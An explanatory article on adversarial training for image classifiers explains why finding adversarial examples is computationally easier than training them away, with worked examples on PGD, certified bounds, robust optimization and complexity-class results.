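# Why finding failures is easier than training them away: what adversarial training can and cannot guarantee

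## What must an attacker find, and what must a trainer find?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an attack has altered to make the model fail. The aim is robustness, which means that the model keeps giving correct outputs however an attacker alters its inputs, within stated limits. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most effective and persistent defenses. However, it leaves many failures. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares on it classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27–64% when an attack can shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

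A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a long list of pixel values, and outputs a label. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

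That average does not account for an adversary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed specifically to force a wrong output. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ makes this exact by specifying which changes to an input count. It usually contains every change $\delta$ that moves no single pixel value by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This set is used more for convenience than because it describes real attackers. Someone disguising malware, for example, can rewrite as much of the file as they like, so long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call such sets highly limited, but they think that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

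Small changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up across many pixels. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a picture of a pig that a network labels an airliner after invisible noise is added, and they explain the effect with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w^\top x$. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if every weight has size 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.031, the score shifts by about 0.96, even though each value contributes only about 0.0003. With random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 55 times smaller. Deep networks are not linear, but many are built from linear pieces, so the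 same arithmetic applies locally. A model that withstands random noise can therefore still fail against an attacker who can see its weights.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the training objective:

$$W(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

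$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[W(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

The first line is the inner problem. With the parameters fixed, the attacker must find the allowed change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on this example. That maximum is the worst-case loss, $W$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In the outer problem, the trainer must find the parameters $\theta$ that minimize this average.

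The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the parameters, because the maximum is inside the minimum. The trainer must first choose a single $\theta$ to use for every input and every perturbation. If the trainer reduced $\rho(\theta)$ to nearly zero, the model would be protected against all attacks within $\mathcal{S}$, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

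### The attack and the training loop

For a deep network, the loss is a bumpy function of $\delta$, and nobody solves the inner problem exactly at the scale that training needs. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attack starts from a random point in the allowed box around the original image $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Unlike training, the attack differentiates with respect to the pixels and holds the parameters fixed. It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and shifts each pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the box's edge.

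Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and, for simplicity, the attack starts at the original image. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The image's other 3,071 values are updated by the same rule at the same time. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 when training on CIFAR-10, and practice has changed little since. *SORA* (2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 for the stronger of its two PGD training attacks.

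Adversarial training wraps this attack in an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and run the attack on each example to get a perturbation $\delta$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$ with respect to $\theta$, treating $\delta$ as a constant.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step against the average of these gradients.
5. Draw a new batch and attack again, since the old perturbations targeted the old parameters.

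The model trains only on the examples that step 2 finds, so a weak attack can ruin the procedure. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version of PGD that takes less computation because it uses a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples, and it scored 95.1% against FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images. It scored 0.0% against PGD because it had fitted the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces.

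The same network did much better after training with PGD, correctly classifying 87.3% of unaltered images and 50.0% of images under a seven-step PGD attack. But accuracy fell to 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps, with the same parameters and perturbation set. On 10,000 test images, the longer search found about 420 more failures.

### Two statements and their proofs

Leave out the averages, and take a single example $(x, y)$. An attacker facing fixed parameters wants this to be true:

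$$\exists\, \delta \in \mathcal{S}:\; f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

or in words, there is an allowed input that fails. The trainer wants this:

$$\exists\, \theta\;\; \forall\, \delta \in \mathcal{S}:\; f_\theta(x+\delta) = y.$$

The trainer must find parameters $\theta$ for which every allowed input passes. Whoever proposes a $\theta$ must therefore also show that no attack on it succeeds, which is the negation of the attacker's claim that some allowed input fails. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) use this difference in form to place the two tasks in different complexity classes, even when the trainer has only one example to protect.

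Once an attacker has the input, they can easily prove their statement by running the classifier on it and checking the label. It doesn't matter whether the input came from a gradient method, a lucky guess or someone else.

A heuristic attack that finds nothing does not guarantee robustness, as Marro and Lombardi note. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that a stronger attack might still succeed. A search would prove robustness only if it covered every allowed image, and there are too many to check by brute force. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 whole-number shifts, from −8 to +8, there are roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed images around a single photograph.

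Random sampling barely helps to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it, so the results would almost always match those of a system that never fails. Gradient attacks are far better at finding failures, but the number of steps they need varies enormously. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues fooled an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in a median of three steps per image. Some images take thousands of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

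Doldo and colleagues found one case where an attack can safely stop early. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point, so if PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever. This proves only that PGD will never succeed *from that starting point*. A failing input may still exist elsewhere in the box.

### A table small enough to check

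Suppose there are only four possible parameter settings and three allowed inputs.

| Parameter setting | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | passes | passes |
| B | passes | fails | passes |
| C | passes | passes | fails |
| D | passes | passes | passes |

An attacker is given a row and needs to find one bad cell in it. Against A, input 1 is enough. The trainer has to find a row with no bad cells, and only D qualifies. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the worst-case loss is 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D, so D solves the min-max problem. If row D were removed, the trainer's statement would be false, because every remaining setting has a failure and no amount of training would change that.

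Suppose the trainer starts at A and fixes failures as they come in. The attacker reports input 1, and the trainer moves to B, which passes it. The attacker reports input 2, and the trainer moves to C, which passes it. The attacker then reports input 3, and the trainer moves back to A, which passes it. Each move fixes the reported failure, but the worst-case loss stays at 1 throughout.

A trainer can keep a list of every failure reported so far and require the model to pass on all of them. This rules out A and B after two reports and C after the third, which leaves D. The method works with three inputs, but with $10^{3780}$ of them the list will only ever cover a tiny fraction of the perturbation set, and the trainer has to hope that repairs carry over to inputs nobody has tried.

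Sometimes they do carry over, because one gradient step in a real network changes its behaviour on many inputs at once, whereas the table treats each cell as separate. When Mądry and colleagues tracked the loss on newly generated adversarial examples during training, it fell steadily. The objective alone does not rule out cycling, but whether it happens in a given system is an empirical question.

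### Bounds from both sides

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers usually report "robust accuracy" as the share that it classifies correctly under a particular attack. The reported number is an upper bound on the true one, because every failure the attack misses counts as a success.

Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define it as the share of inputs for which the network is provably robust. A verifier, the program that looks for such proofs, may run out of time on an input that is in fact perfectly safe, and that input then goes uncounted. Hence:

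$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

For losses the order is reversed, so an attack gives a value at or below the worst-case loss and a certificate gives one at or above it. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds the condition that inputs with different correct labels should be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart if the left-hand side is to be read as a lower bound on accuracy against a real adversary. Otherwise a permitted change could turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and keeping the old label would be a mistake.

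The two bounds narrow down robust accuracy much more for some networks than for others. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, using AutoAttack, the field's standard test, which is a fixed set of four attacks. They trained one network partly to lower a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss. It scored 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The other network, trained with plain adversarial training, scored 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network may well be more robust, but these figures cannot establish that, because its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 42%.

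### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that training failures away is harder than finding them could mean that it takes more computation, which is true of today's methods. Seven-step PGD training needs seven gradient computations to attack each batch and an eighth to update the parameters, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, which itself runs over the whole dataset many times. An attacker may need only three gradient computations and one image. But this compares current methods, and someone could invent a way to train that takes less computation. Showing that *no* method closes the gap requires complexity theory.

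Training failures away could also be harder than finding them in the sense that it takes more data. An attacker can work with one input, while a trainer wants the model to be robust on inputs that were not in the training set. Robustness on the training images does not automatically extend to new ones. It can even get worse on new images while it improves on the training images, which researchers call robust overfitting.

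Or it could mean that the trainer has less reason to believe the job is done. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since it requires that no attack succeed. This problem would remain even if the other two were solved. A trainer who was given setting D would still have to check all three cells to know what they had. A trainer can also be confident about how robust a network is without having made it robust. For the certified network of Melis and colleagues, the bounds on the failure rate are less than a percentage point apart, and they establish that the network fails on more than 63% of test images.

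## When does robust optimization give a real guarantee?

For some models, a trainer can find good parameters and prove at the same time that no allowed input makes the model fail. The proofs come from robust optimization, the mathematics of making decisions with uncertain data, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski developed from the late 1990s. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as robust optimization applied to deep networks. The objective is the same, but deep networks lack the properties the older proofs require.

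### Decide once, then face the worst case

Suppose a planner has to fix a decision $x$, such as how much of each raw material to buy, before learning some numbers $u$, such as how pure the materials are. All the planner knows is that $u$ lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, write the general problem as

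$$\min_x f_0(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x, u_i) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } u_i \in \mathcal{U}_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The decision must satisfy every constraint for every value of $u_i$ in its set, and the guarantee doesn't cover values outside the set. If the cost is also uncertain, the planner can minimize a number $t$ subject to the cost being at most $t$ for every allowed $u$, which is the min-max objective again.

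This problem, known as the robust counterpart, has infinitely many constraints whenever an uncertainty set contains a continuous range of values. For a linear constraint they collapse into one. Suppose $a \cdot x \le b$ must hold while each coefficient $a_i$ can lie anywhere within $r$ of a known value $\bar a_i$. For a fixed $x$, the left side is largest when every coefficient moves by $r$ in the direction of the sign of $x_i$. So all the constraints hold exactly when

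$$\bar a \cdot x + r \sum_i |x_i| \le b.$$

We can remove the absolute values by adding a variable $v_i$ for each $i$, requiring $-v_i \le x_i \le v_i$, and replacing $|x_i|$ with $v_i$. With $n$ coefficients, the infinite family becomes $2n+1$ linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. Any solution satisfies the whole family, so there is no need to search for violations afterwards.

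Robust optimization can even be easier to compute than working with probabilities. Bertsimas and colleagues studied how to divide an investment among ten risky assets and cash. They solved 600 robust versions of the problem in under ten minutes, while eight versions that limited the exact probability of a loss took about 5.2 hours.

However, they warn that the robust version of an easy problem can be intractable, depending on how hard the worst case is to find. In the linear constraint, the worst value of each coefficient doesn't depend on the others. If a constraint curves upwards in $u$, the worst case over a box is at a corner, and a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. Finding the worst corner is NP-hard even for quadratic functions, which means that an efficient general method would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in the class NP.

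### A linear classifier, worked through

The same algebra gives a robust linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its margin, $y(w \cdot x)$, is positive when the prediction is right. As in the pig example, an attacker who can change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the worst margin is

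$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y\, w \cdot (x+\delta) = y(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Take $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $x = (0.4, -0.2, 0.2)$ and $y = +1$. The margin without an attack is $0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1$, and the absolute weights sum to 3.5.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Worst allowed input | Worst margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.51 |
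| 0.4 | (0, 0.2, −0.2) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best attack leaves a margin of 0.4, so every allowed input has a margin of at least 0.4. The prediction first becomes vulnerable at $\varepsilon = 1.1/3.5$, or about 0.31.

The last column uses the two-class cross-entropy loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. Since this falls as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y(w \cdot x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\right)\right).$$

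This function no longer involves an attacker, and it is convex in $w$, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Standard methods can therefore get as close as desired to the lowest average worst-case loss on the training set.

Changing the weights to $w = (2, 0, 0)$ lowers the ordinary margin to 0.8, but it also lowers the sum of the absolute weights to 2, so the worst margin at $\varepsilon = 0.35$ rises from −0.125 to 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, even the best weights fail, because the allowed box contains the all-zero input, where every classifier of this form scores zero.

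### When the order of moves stops mattering

A more general guarantee holds when the objective $F(\theta, \delta)$ is convex in the trainer's variables and concave in the attacker's, where concave means that it curves downwards or is flat. If $F$ is also continuous, and both sides choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, the minimax theorem gives

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta F(\theta, \delta) = \max_\delta \min_\theta F(\theta, \delta).$$

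The attacker moves second on the left side and has to commit first on the right. Moving second never hurts the attacker, and by the theorem it doesn't help here either. John von Neumann proved the original version, for two-player games, in 1928.

The equality can fail when the trainer has only separate options. Take the earlier table of parameter settings without row D, so that A, B and C each fail on one input. A trainer who must commit to a setting first has a loss of 1, because the attacker can then pick the input on which it fails. If the attacker had to pick first, the trainer could choose a setting that passes that input, and the loss would be 0. The order stops mattering if both sides can choose at random. A trainer who gives each setting a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1/3 on every input, and an attacker who picks each input with equal probability causes an average loss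 of 1/3 against every setting.

First-order methods, which use only gradients, also solve such problems by averaging. The trainer who cycled from A to B to C and back never got the worst-case loss below 1, but averaging over a full cycle gives each setting a weight of one third, which is the optimal mixture.

*Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) turns this into an algorithm for convex-concave robust problems. In each round, gradient steps change the uncertain data to make the current decision worse, and an ordinary solver then finds a new decision with the data held fixed. Within on the order of $G^2D^2/\tau^2$ solver calls, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradients and $D$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the algorithm either correctly reports that no robust decision exists or returns the average of its decisions, which is robust to within an error of $2\tau$.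 Halving the error takes four times as many calls.

The average works because a convex function's value at an average point is at most the average of its values. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. The loss isn't concave in the perturbation $\delta$ either. Concavity fails even for the linear classifier with cross-entropy, whose loss curves upwards in $\delta$. That classifier still has a guarantee because its score is linear, so there is a formula for the worst $\delta$.

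### Charging the attacker for distance

It is possible to make the inner problem concave by changing what the attacker maximizes. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move an input as far as they like but charge for the distance:

$$\phi_\lambda(\theta; x, y) = \max_{x'} \left\{ L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, c(x', x) \right\}.$$

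Suppose the cost $c$ is half the squared distance between $x'$ and $x$, and the loss is smooth with constant $K$, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ times the distance moved. The curvature of the loss is then at most $K$ in any direction, and the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from it everywhere. With $K = 3$ and $\lambda = 5$, the penalized loss has a curvature of at most −2, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent quickly gets close to it. Because the maximum is unique, the trainer's gradient is also exact, by Danskin's theorem.

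The certificate follows from the definition of $\phi_\lambda$. For every example and every altered input $x'$,

$$L(\theta, x', y) \le \phi_\lambda(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, c(x', x).$$

Now let an attacker alter a whole set of examples at an average cost of at most $B$. Averaging both sides gives

$$\text{average loss under attack} \;\le\; \lambda B + \text{average of } \phi_\lambda.$$

The right side can be computed, and it bounds every attack within the budget, including those that use the whole budget on a few vulnerable examples. The method is called distributionally robust because the attacker can shift the whole distribution of data. The bound holds as it stands for a given set of test examples. To extend it from training data to the whole population, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term, which they admit may be too large for security-critical uses.

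The guarantee about where training ends up is weaker. Training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, up to an error from solving the inner problem only approximately. The loss may still be high there, but then the certificate will be high too, so the trainer will know.

Practical networks usually break the smoothness assumption. Most use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalized problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and they use a smooth alternative. Even with a smooth network, $\lambda$ has to exceed $K$, which rules out large attack budgets. Below that level, the inner problem may have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. The computed $\phi_\lambda$ would then be too small, and the certificate would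 no longer be an upper bound. When they trained a smooth network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Their method did worse than ordinary adversarial training against large perturbations.

### Proofs for adversarially trained networks

Other proofs keep the hard limit on perturbations and restrict the network or the data instead. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) study networks with an enormous number of neurons in each layer. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) allows any number of neurons but requires simple data.

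| Proof | Main assumptions | What it proves | What practical networks break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Huge width; parameters stay near their random starting values; a robust classifier exists there | Low training loss against the attack used in training | Width, and staying near the start |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two layers with ReLU; huge width; training inputs well separated | Low training loss against the attack used in training | Width and depth |
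| Mianjy and Arora | Two layers; a linear classifier separates the classes by more than the attack size; a modified attack loss | Low error on new data under any allowed attack, except for narrow errors | Linear separability and depth |

Width helps because a very wide network can fit its training data while each parameter barely moves. Close to the starting point $\theta_0$, the output is almost linear in the parameters, so the loss is almost convex in them and much of the convex theory applies. For the best of the parameter settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ that training visits, Gao and colleagues prove that

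$$\min_{t \le T} L_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta \text{ near } \theta_0} L_*(\theta) + \tau.$$

The $L_*$ on the right is the average worst-case loss on the training set, but the $L_{\mathcal{A}}$ on the left is only the loss under $\mathcal{A}$, the attack used in training. In the theorem, $\mathcal{A}$ can be any rule for choosing a perturbation, including one that leaves every image unchanged. Even the FGSM-trained network that failed completely against PGD could satisfy a bound of this kind.

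The required width is also far beyond anything practical. For a network with $H$ layers whose parameters stay within a distance set by $R$ of their initial values, the width must be of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$. With ten layers, $R = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is $10^{23}$ neurons per layer, times an unspecified constant. The bound is also useful only if its right side is small. Gao and colleagues ensure this by assuming that a robust classifier exists near the initial parameters, and their estimate of the width needed to express one grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

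Zhang and colleagues remove that assumption by constructing the classifier. It compares an input with each training example and outputs that example's label if the two are close. They then show that a wide network with weights near their initial values can approximate this classifier. The construction is essentially memorization, which is why the proof covers the training data but not new images.

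The required width depends on a separation $s = \Delta(\Delta - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two training inputs of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is now the distance an attacker can move an input. The width is polynomial in the input dimension and in $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Suppose $n = 50{,}000$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If $\Delta$ is about 1.22, as for random high-dimensional inputs, $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$ is roughly 14,000. If the closest pair is only 0.3 apart, it is about $10^{95}$. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out the few examples that are too close together and counting them as errors.

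A network may be unable to become robust if its weights stay close to their starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks of width $m$ in which no neuron's weights move further than about $1/\sqrt{m}$ from their random starting values. With high probability, every such network has a robust test error of at least 0.9 against perturbations of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, for inputs of length 1 with $d$ dimensions. A single gradient step finds these failures, and adversarial training can't remove them while the weights stay within this region. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption may be false.

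That doesn't quite refute the two convergence proofs, because both let individual neurons move further, relative to their starting weights, than Wang and colleagues allow. Their theorem also needs a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If that constant were 1, no width would qualify until $d$ reached about three million, roughly a thousand times the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. Still, their experiments are consistent with the theorem. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it improved when the weights could move further. So the networks that are easiest to analyse may be poorly suited to robustness.

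### A guarantee for new data

Mianjy and Arora avoid this problem by putting the restriction on the data. They assume that some linear classifier separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the attack size $\varepsilon$. Their networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero.

Mianjy and Arora also change the attack. The usual attack increases $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin. When the network is confidently right, the slope of this function is close to zero, so plain gradient ascent barely moves. At $z = 5$, the slope has size 0.007. Their attack increases $-\log(1+e^z)$ instead, whose slope has size 0.993 at the same point. Both functions are highest where the margin is lowest, but the new one is concave in $z$, which lets them prove that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack whenever a sufficiently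 strong one exists.

The result covers robust error on new data under every allowed perturbation, which neither wide-network proof does. The number of training steps is proportional to $1/((\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\tau^2)$, so it grows as the attack size $\varepsilon$ approaches the margin $\gamma$. Raising $\varepsilon$ from $0.5\gamma$ to $0.9\gamma$ takes about 25 times as many steps.

The guarantee counts only attacks that push the score past zero by at least some amount $\beta$, so it leaves out attacks that succeed by less. Mianjy and Arora can make $\beta$ as small as they like by starting with smaller output weights, but this shrinks all the network's scores in the same proportion, so the gap is no smaller relative to them. The gap closes only when $\alpha = 1$, which makes the network linear. A bigger limitation is the assumption that a linear classifier can separate the data robustly.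 As they acknowledge, nobody needs a neural network for such data, and a linear classifier can't robustly separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

Even a proof that training converges to the most robust classifier can be of little practical use if convergence is slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse ordinary gradient descent on a network of two ReLU neurons with two training points, at −1 and +1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, halfway between them. Once the network classifies both points correctly and its loss is low enough, the boundary does approach 0, but for almost all starting values its distance after $t$ steps shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. If the distance were exactly $1/\ln t$, halving it would require squaring the number of steps. Getting within 0.1 would take about 22,000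 steps, and within 0.01 about $10^{43}$.

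## Is robust training provably harder than attacking?

The guarantees so far rely on special structure, such as a linear score or data that a linear classifier can separate. For ReLU networks in general, Marro and Lombardi proved that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, robust training belongs to a harder complexity class than attacking. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks in its proof do not resemble trained image classifiers.

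### Yes-or-no questions and their proofs

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A method counts as efficient if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that has an efficient method.

A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. "Can an attacker fool this network on this image?" is in NP because an altered image that fools the network proves that the answer is yes. "Is this network robust on this image?" is in coNP because the same altered image proves that the answer is no. A "yes" to this second question has no obvious short proof.

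When the parameters can vary, the question becomes whether any setting makes the network robust on this image. A trainer who answers yes can name the parameters, but checking them is itself a coNP question. Questions of the form "is there a $\theta$ such that every $\delta$ passes an efficient check?" make up $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This level contains both NP and coNP, and each further switch between "there is" and "for every" adds another level.

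A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class can be translated efficiently into it, so an efficient method for answering it would work for them all.

Most researchers believe that these classes all differ, but nobody has proved it. If P equalled NP, the hierarchy would collapse into P, and attacking and robust training would both have efficient methods. The gap between them depends on the stronger conjecture that NP and coNP differ. If NP and coNP were equal, every robust network would have a short proof of its robustness. A trainer could then supply that proof with the parameters, and robust training would be in NP, just like attacking. Training is therefore in a harder class only if some robust networks have no short proof that no attack exists.

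### From formulas to networks

Marro and Lombardi consider ReLU networks whose inputs take a fixed number of bits, as ordinary image files do. They prove that each of the three questions is complete for its class:

| Question about a ReLU network and one input | Complete for |
|---|---|
| Does some allowed change to the input change the label? | NP |
| Does every allowed change keep the label? | coNP |
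| Does some valid setting of the parameters make every allowed change keep the label? | $\Sigma_2^P$ |

The same results hold for other ways of measuring the size of a perturbation, and for any classifier that runs efficiently. They also limit how much a better attack could help a trainer. Even using a perfect attack that took no time to run, no efficient method could solve every instance of the training problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

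The proofs turn logical formulas into networks. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether the variables in a Boolean formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. 3-SAT is an NP-complete version in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

ReLUs can compute logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not $a$" is $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" is $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and "$a$ or $b$" is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network first needs a switch that turns them into truth values. If $\mu$ is the smallest possible gap between two values, then

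$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(v) - \text{ReLU}(v-\mu)}{\mu}$$

is 0 when $v \le 0$ and 1 when $v \ge \mu$. Applied to a pixel's value minus ½, it gives 1 for every pixel above ½ and 0 for the rest.

For the attack theorem, the original image has every pixel at ½ and the budget is ½, so the attacker can choose any image with values from 0 to 1. The network gives the original image label 0. It gives any other image label 1 if the image's truth values satisfy the formula, and label 0 otherwise. Fooling the network is therefore the same task as satisfying the formula, so an efficient attack that always worked would solve 3-SAT.

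For the training theorem, Marro and Lombardi split the formula's variables into two groups. One group becomes parameters, which the trainer sets to 0 or 1, and the other remains pixels, which the attacker controls. The original image still gets label 0 for every setting of the parameters. The attacker sees the parameters and looks for pixels that, together with them, make the formula true. The trainer needs parameters for which no such pixels exist.

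Take the formula

$$(x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (x \text{ or not } y),$$

where $x$ is now a Boolean parameter and $y$ is the truth value of a single pixel.

| Trainer's $x$ | Attacker's $y$ | $x$ or $y$ | $x$ or not $y$ | Whole formula | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | succeeds |
| true | false | true | true | true | succeeds |
| false | true | true | false | false | fails |
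| false | false | false | true | false | fails |

If $x$ is true, both values of $y$ satisfy the formula, so every attack succeeds. If $x$ is false, neither does, so the trainer must set $x$ to false. The trainer needs a value of $x$ that makes the formula false for every $y$ ($\exists x\, \forall y$), not just for one particular $y$.

For example, the formula $(x \text{ or } y)$ and $(\text{not } x \text{ or not } y)$ is true when exactly one of the two variables is true, so each setting of $x$ makes the formula true for one value of $y$ but not the other. Neither setting is robust, and the same was true of A, B and C in the earlier table.

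A trainer has two settings to try with one such parameter, and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of settings with 300. For each combination, the trainer has to rule out every choice of pixels as a successful attack.

### Why a constant classifier does not solve the problem

Marro and Lombardi call a network robust on an image if the label it gives stays the same under every allowed change to the image, whether or not that label is correct. A trainer who could choose all the weights could meet this definition just by setting those in the last layer to zero, which makes the network give every image the same label.

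The proof rules this out by restricting which parameters are valid. In the appendix, a setting is valid only if every adjustable parameter is exactly 0 or 1, and the rest of the network, which computes the formula, is fixed. The main text states the theorem's condition as "if the parameters are valid, then the network is robust". Any invalid setting meets that condition automatically, so $x = 0.5$ would solve the training problem for every formula. The proof works with the appendix's condition, which requires the parameters to be both valid *and* robust.

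Even so, every robust network in the construction is a constant classifier. The attacker's box covers all possible images, so a network that is robust at its centre gives label 0 to everything, as happens in the example when $x$ is set to false. The hard part is determining whether any of the few permitted settings switches label 1 off. Real trainers can adjust far more, but they also need the network to classify other images correctly, which the theorem doesn't require.

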